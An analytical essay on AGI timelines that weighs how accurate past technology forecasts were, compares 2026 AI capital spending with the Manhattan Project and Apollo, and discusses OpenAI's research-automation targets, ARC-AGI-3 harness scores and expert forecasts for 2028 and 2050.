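A few researchers have avoided the worst selection bias by grading every forecast they could from an old set of technology forecasts, including the failures. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did little better than anyone else, even in their own fields. Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so always predicting no change would not have made a forecaster much more accurate.

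In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the forecasts. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each of the eight panellists rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 percent of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

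Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they might have meant something weaker, but found that they separately listed "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour. They must therefore have considered the innovations on the main list more than 83 percent likely. He adds that many forecasts were vaguely worded and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 for their estimates, so it is hard to say how difficult the test was.

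Forecasts about computing did much better than the others. Albright sorted the 100 innovations into nine fields. The panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and no more than 50 percent in any other field.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields. A statement counted as true if anyone in the world had shown a fully tested system, put one on sale or begun using it, and graders could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communication, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

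*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used a stricter test, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of 128 technology forecasts for ten or more years ahead, 47 (37 percent) succeeded. Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21 percent of the time. Across all subjects, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those that relied on expert opinion. All the successful expert forecasts came from a single 1964 document.

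| Forecasts | What counted as success | Share that succeeded | Computing or information technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process | Under 50% | No separate figure |
| 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Panel average of 2 or lower | About 45% | About 80% |
| 81 military technologies predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | Available by the deadline, with partial credit | 76% | 87% |
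| 128 technology forecasts for ten or more years ahead | Happened close to the predicted date | 37% | No separate figure |

Most of the difference between 76 and 37 percent probably comes from the rules, since an invention that arrived ten years early would satisfy the Army's scientists and could fail Mullins's test. But the choice of documents also matters. Mullins and three other researchers had earlier applied the same 30 percent rule to other technology forecasts, and Kott and Perconti report that only 14 percent of those for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Open Philanthropy chose the documents for the 2018 study, partly for their analytical rigour.

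Selection affects these samples in other ways. Mullins's team could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts and left the rest out. Her finding that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late covers only the 236 forecasts, out of 423 in the statistical analysis, whose events had happened. Forecasts of events that still haven't happened may be the most overoptimistic, but they aren't counted in the average. The finding also leaves out twelve forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. Kott and Perconti did not look for important technologies that forecasters had failed to predict, and they consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work.

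### Which rate applies to AGI

The successful forecasts of 1967 mostly concerned cheaper and more widespread versions of machines that already existed. Albright, quoted by Kott and Perconti, suggested that accurate forecasts were possible because people could already see computers improving and getting cheaper in 1967. The failed forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky also concerned computers, but they were about abilities that no machine yet had. This difference weakens the argument enthusiasts could make for applying the 80 percent rate to AGI because it is a computing technology.

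In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) drew a different lesson from Kahn and Wiener's book. He points out that extending the trends of 1966 would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. He suspects that this exception has led people to exaggerate how fast the rest of the world is changing. The outlook for AGI depends heavily on whether progress will continue to follow electronics, as it has while developers could improve models by adding computation, or will require discoveries that arrive at the pace of other sciences.

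Extending a trend in computing does not guarantee accuracy either. Kurzweil relied heavily on exponential progress, but when the blogger Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists, he put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. These are one person's informal grades, and a more generous reader might grade Kurzweil higher.

The 37 percent success rate from Mullins's sample does not simply apply to each published AGI date, because AGI forecasts contradict one another. If three people name dates so far apart that at most one can be right, their chances can't total more than 100 percent, but 37 percent each would total 111 percent. The studies are better suited to correcting confidence. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure of a technology thirty years ahead should know that Kahn and Wiener were about that sure and were right less than half the time.

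### Choosing cases before looking at the outcomes

Forecasters can guard against most of these faults by deciding which cases to count before they know how the cases ended. Nobody has yet done this for a broad class of ambitious technologies, but the work would be fairly simple to organise:

1. *Fix the class in advance.* The forecaster writes down a rule that does not depend on success, such as every technical goal that a national academy or government agency called feasible between 1920 and 1970. The rule also says when the clock starts and what ends it, for example a first working system. Bloom did something similar for mathematics when he chose 68 open conjectures before any model attempted them.
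2. *Include the failures.* The cases should come from documents of the time, such as funding plans and conference proceedings, because later histories mostly remember what worked. A goal that is still open stays in the sample. Fusion power, for instance, would count as roughly seventy years without success. Dropping it would make the remaining goals look faster than they were.
3. *Use several classes.* The forecaster repeats the count for other reasonable classes, such as large government programmes or earlier forecasts about AI, and checks how far they overlap, since two classes that share most of their cases are hardly independent evidence.

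The reference classes will probably disagree, so the forecaster must decide how much weight to give each. In the discussion of *Multitudinous outside views*, its writer accepted that a simple average usually beats a single model, but thought it better still to work out what each model shows. If large programmes suggested a 9 percent chance of AGI by some date and earlier AI forecasts suggested 2 percent, an average of 5.5 percent would hide the most useful result, that the answer depends on whether AGI is more like Apollo or the goals that Simon and Minsky set.

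## Whether AI in 2026 resembles the programmes that succeeded

In 2020 Levin and Maas judged, mostly from the behaviour of well-informed people, that a large programme could not yet achieve AGI. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and none had secured even a few billion dollars a year. No government seemed to have started a crash programme, and Levin and Maas thought a secret one would at least have caused persistent rumours. They concluded that laboratories, investors and governments all believed the basic research was unfinished.

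By November 2026, AGI research had the money it lacked in 2020, and one laboratory had set a date for automating its own research, but no government had publicly started a programme to build AGI. If the lack of money and plans in 2020 was evidence that AGI was far off, their arrival should be some evidence that it is closer, though the strength of that evidence depends on why they arrived.

### More money than Apollo

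In 2020, the largest commitment Levin and Maas could cite was Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in OpenAI over several years. They pointed out that five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion a year and would surely invest far more if convinced that AGI was close.

Of those five companies, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are among today's largest spenders, along with Meta, but Apple and Intel are not. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the full year, mainly because of AI.

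| | Spending in one year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak year of Apollo | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned for 2026 | $720–740 billion | About 2.4% |

The first two amounts come from Berg and Ho, who applied the historical shares to the American economy of 2025. The last share also uses 2025 GDP, so it is slightly too high for 2026. Even so, the four companies plan to spend about three times NASA's peak share and six times the Manhattan Project's. Amazon's $220 billion alone is well above the Manhattan Project's figure.

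Levin and Maas did not expect this. They thought only a few of the richest governments could afford a crash programme.

But only part of this money goes towards building more capable models. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and all four companies build data centres to serve customers as well as to train models. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that sales at Microsoft's cloud division rose 48 percent in a year to $33.2 billion in the third quarter, and that Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Meta warned investors that its new AI app was using a great deal of computing power. If a sixth of the four companies' spending went towards better models, it would match the Manhattan Project's peak year, and a third would match Apollo's.

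Commercial demand also makes the spending weaker evidence that AGI is close. Nobody could have sold a partly developed atomic bomb, so the government had no reason to pay for Oak Ridge unless it expected a working one. AI companies can sell systems that fall far short of AGI. An executive who thought AGI was fifty years away might still build the same data centres, as long as cloud sales kept growing. Levin and Maas were right that a laboratory attracting vastly more money has probably found productive ways to use it, but it may be using the money to make office software rather than to get closer to AGI.

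The money also depends on investors, who can lose patience sooner than a wartime government. Love and Soper report that Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount in one day in October 2026, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value, after its search advertising grew at the slowest rate in five quarters. The companies have borrowed heavily and taken on trillions of dollars in future obligations. None of the four abandoned its plans in response, although Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

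### What a government could still add

Berg and Ho's AI Manhattan Project would be started by the government, bring private companies' computing power under one organisation, and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. AI spending in 2026 is on that scale, but no government is in charge and the companies compete with one another.

Their estimate, described earlier, put a national project about two years ahead of ordinary growth in computation. They assumed a budget of $244 billion a year, which was high by government standards, but they found that American companies would spend roughly that much on Nvidia's AI hardware anyway if past growth continued.

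Most of the gain would therefore come from pooling. In one calculation, they add up the hardware that companies would buy anyway, equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, and assume a single project uses all of it for 100 days. Even if the government built no extra power stations, pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computation. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this would bring progress forward by roughly a year.

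In 1942 no company was building uranium plants for its own customers, and without the government the bomb would probably have taken far longer. Berg and Ho estimate that a government that took over AI research now would gain a year or two of growth in computation. The absence of a government programme is therefore less informative than it was in 2020, because officials who believed AGI was close might reasonably leave the work to companies that already spend more than the Apollo programme did.

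The American government's programmes are small by comparison. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models. The total is about 1 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said it was "limited by funding". Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for the mission's work.

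The mission also has a different aim, which is to speed up science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year and describes their purpose as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science".

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has an even more ambitious name, but its job is to review policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It has 120 days to report on risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A government could commission such a review whether it expected AGI in two years or in forty.

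A secret programme remains possible. Levin and Maas noted that a government could covertly support private companies and spread the computing over many sites, which weakens their argument that rumours would have revealed it.

### Whether a target is a plan

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported strong progress towards its goal of an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which would work under human supervision. The previous autumn, it had set a smaller goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and by its own measurements it met that goal on time. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

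In 1961 the Moon landing also had a target date, but NASA's planners could already list the problems they had to solve. Levin and Maas want a similar list for AGI. OpenAI has set a date for building a tool that might help find those problems. A comparable plan for physicists in 1932, who did not know how to build an atomic bomb, would have been to build a machine that could do physics.

Using AI models to make discoveries might still work. The strategy is aimed at the weakest point in the case for a crash programme, that money does not reliably produce discoveries. For that reason, John McCarthy wanted Einsteins to make the basic discoveries before a Manhattan Project began. If models could make them, a company could get discoveries by buying chips, and the distinction between the two stages would matter much less.

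OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, gives some evidence on how close this is. The company estimated how often its agents, models that carry out a series of steps with software tools, finish research tasks without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

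If the second rate kept rising by 22 points every seven months, it would approach 90 percent by March 2028, but there are good reasons not to rely on this projection. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. A researcher who completed every eight-hour assignment might also be unable to choose a good one. The agents' success also varied by task. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

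In October the agents failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced an "intern" capable of some tasks lasting days. The two claims are compatible because the intern works under human direction, while the success rates count only work done alone. The word "intern" could wrongly suggest a new employee who can be left alone with a project for a few days.

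Where ideas come from is a more direct test of the strategy than success rates. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The answers varied more for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Infobae reports that one pretraining researcher credited Codex, the company's programming assistant, with key insights while they worked together. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

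These are recollections by a few employees about their own company's product, so they are weak evidence. But they describe a model contributing to the ideas behind its successor, which the 2020 evidence did not include. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its capacity to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to receive that rating. Some of the researchers Infobae describes complained that the agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people have to check closely. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

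In 2020, Levin and Maas noted that even OpenAI avoided strong public claims about whether its approach would lead all the way to AGI. OpenAI has now gone further than any laboratory had at that time. It has set a goal with a date and says it has met one earlier goal, but it has not published a list of what remains to be done.

### A test that the same model passed and failed

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had goals clear enough that success would be hard to dispute. The nearest equivalent for AI in 2026 might be ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit foundation ARC Prize. It puts a model in a series of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and loses marks if it needs many more actions than a person would. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model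 scored about 0.5%.

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in a test that cost $26,000. ARC Prize also recorded a score of 99.9 percent for the model that day. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what information its model has available during a long task.

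*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher result to OpenAI's software and reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because everyone uses the same one. It is less clear that the lower score is the right one for deciding whether anyone has built AGI. A system consists of a model and the software around it, and people who use notebooks do not lose credit for their intelligence. But if engineers designed the software with this kind of test in mind, the higher score would show less about how the system handles other unfamiliar situations.

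In November TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The new model improved on the old one by a tenth of a point if the test used OpenAI's harness, or by 37 points in under three months if it used the standard harness.

ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI on the basis of either score. A perfect score shows that a system can learn small games about as efficiently as people do, but office work also requires other abilities. IBTimes UK cites OpenAI's results on a test of questions about real spreadsheets and company reports, where GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Users would sometimes get a wrong answer to the other 37.5 percent.

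Martin and Halina's complaint that AGI is a badly defined goal therefore still holds. Researchers can now build demanding tests quickly, but models have overtaken ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest FrontierMath problems within about a year, before either could serve as an agreed criterion for achieving AGI.

### Whether known methods are enough

The case for an immediate crash programme holds only if the field is already on the "runway" to AGI. Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that this would mean a system like GPT-3 lacked only size, and that enough scaling would produce AGI, "whether this would come at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-12".

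Models since then have become much larger, and on mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games they can do things that GPT-3 could not. Size accounts for only part of this improvement. Since 2024 developers have also trained models to work through problems at length by rewarding them for correct answers. Believers in known methods can argue that this was a modest addition, which the field found within a few years while it was scaling up, and that any remaining gaps will close in the same way. Sceptics can answer that size was supposed to be enough and was not. Both descriptions fit the history, and which of them matters for a forecast depends on how many more such additions AGI needs.

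Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly on text does not acquire the understanding of the physical world that animals get by watching and acting in it, and that it cannot plan well without that understanding. If he is right, the four companies are spending several times Apollo's budget on an approach that will not lead to human-level intelligence.

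The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are missing something more basic. Levin and Maas cite him when they suggest that human thought may depend on "computational primitives", elementary operations that nobody has yet identified. More data would not supply these operations to a network that could not represent them. In September, Marcus also disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

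The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strongest versions of both objections. The benchmark tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar situation by acting in it, which is close to what LeCun and Marcus say these models cannot do well. Scores on the less generous harness rose from almost nothing to 62.7 percent in six months. But the games are small and exist only on a screen, so the results provide little evidence about how these models would handle the physical world, which is LeCun's central concern. AGI also covers only cognitive tasks, so LeCun could be right that language models will never match a person's grasp of physical objects and still be wrong about AGI.

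Marcus's argument is harder to test because nobody has identified the operation he thinks is missing. Its best support is the unreliability of current systems. The argument would be weaker if models grew steadily more reliable at long tasks that no program can check. It would become more plausible if they kept improving at games and mathematics while their error rate at ordinary work stayed the same.

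### Forecasts for 2028 and 2050

OpenAI's target is for 2028, while a large expert panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different achievements.

The later date, 2050, comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that this happens. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

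People who quote the date often omit the condition. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance would reach 50 percent some time after 2050, when the chance given the condition reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). The panel is still far more optimistic than Davidson's starting estimate of a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100. The two definitions differ, but much of the gap presumably comes from what AI systems have done, which Davidson deliberately left out.

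The survey also came before GPT-6 Astra. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But the panel's definition requires systems to take over whole occupations, and benchmarks have been a poor guide to how fast that happens.

Forecasters who expect earlier dates usually extend the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, if models can do one day's work, models two years later could do 40 to 64 days' work, enough for a substantial programming project. The group therefore pays particular attention to when AI could fully automate coding, which could happen well before AI can do every other job.

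Someone could accept both this trend and the panel's median. If coding is fully automated in the next few years, the median still leaves more than two decades for the other non-physical occupations. The disagreement is about how quickly those occupations would follow. If automated coders and researchers greatly accelerate AI research, the rest should follow within a few years, and 2050 is much too late. If a shortage of ideas, the time experiments take or a shortage of work that can be checked automatically holds research back, the gap could be long. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

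### What would change the picture

Some future observations would help to show whether AI in 2026 resembles the programmes that succeeded. The most useful would be hard to explain by commercial demand or by a benchmark that happens to suit the models.

| | Would favour a runway | Would favour missing discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A laboratory publishes the separate problems that remain and solves them roughly on schedule | Targets move, or laboratories meet them only by redefining them |
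| Source of ideas | Researchers in most areas credit models with central ideas, and outsiders confirm it | Models carry out more of the work while people still supply the ideas |
| Long tasks | Success rises on a fixed set of tasks that no program can check | Success rises only on tasks that people select for delegation |
| New tests | Models do well on an unfamiliar benchmark the day it appears | Each new benchmark starts near zero and takes months of development to beat |
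| Money | Companies keep investing in research after sales growth slows | Laboratories say they could not use a much larger budget |
| Rival methods | Systems built on current designs learn physical tasks from little data | A design like the one LeCun wants overtakes them |

A government programme would be harder to interpret. If the United States pooled the companies' computers under one organisation, Levin and Maas would take it as a sign that officials with access to secret information thought AGI was near. But officials might do this out of fear of China, and DARPA has misjudged when to start a programme once before.

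OpenAI's March 2028 target will provide an early check. If OpenAI has a system by then that can choose research questions, pursue them for months and produce results that outside researchers value, it will be hard to argue that people must supply the theory before money can help. But missing the date by a year or two would be only weak evidence about AGI, since the system could still succeed later. A more serious failure would be a system that completed almost every assigned task while progress still depended on the same few people deciding what to try.
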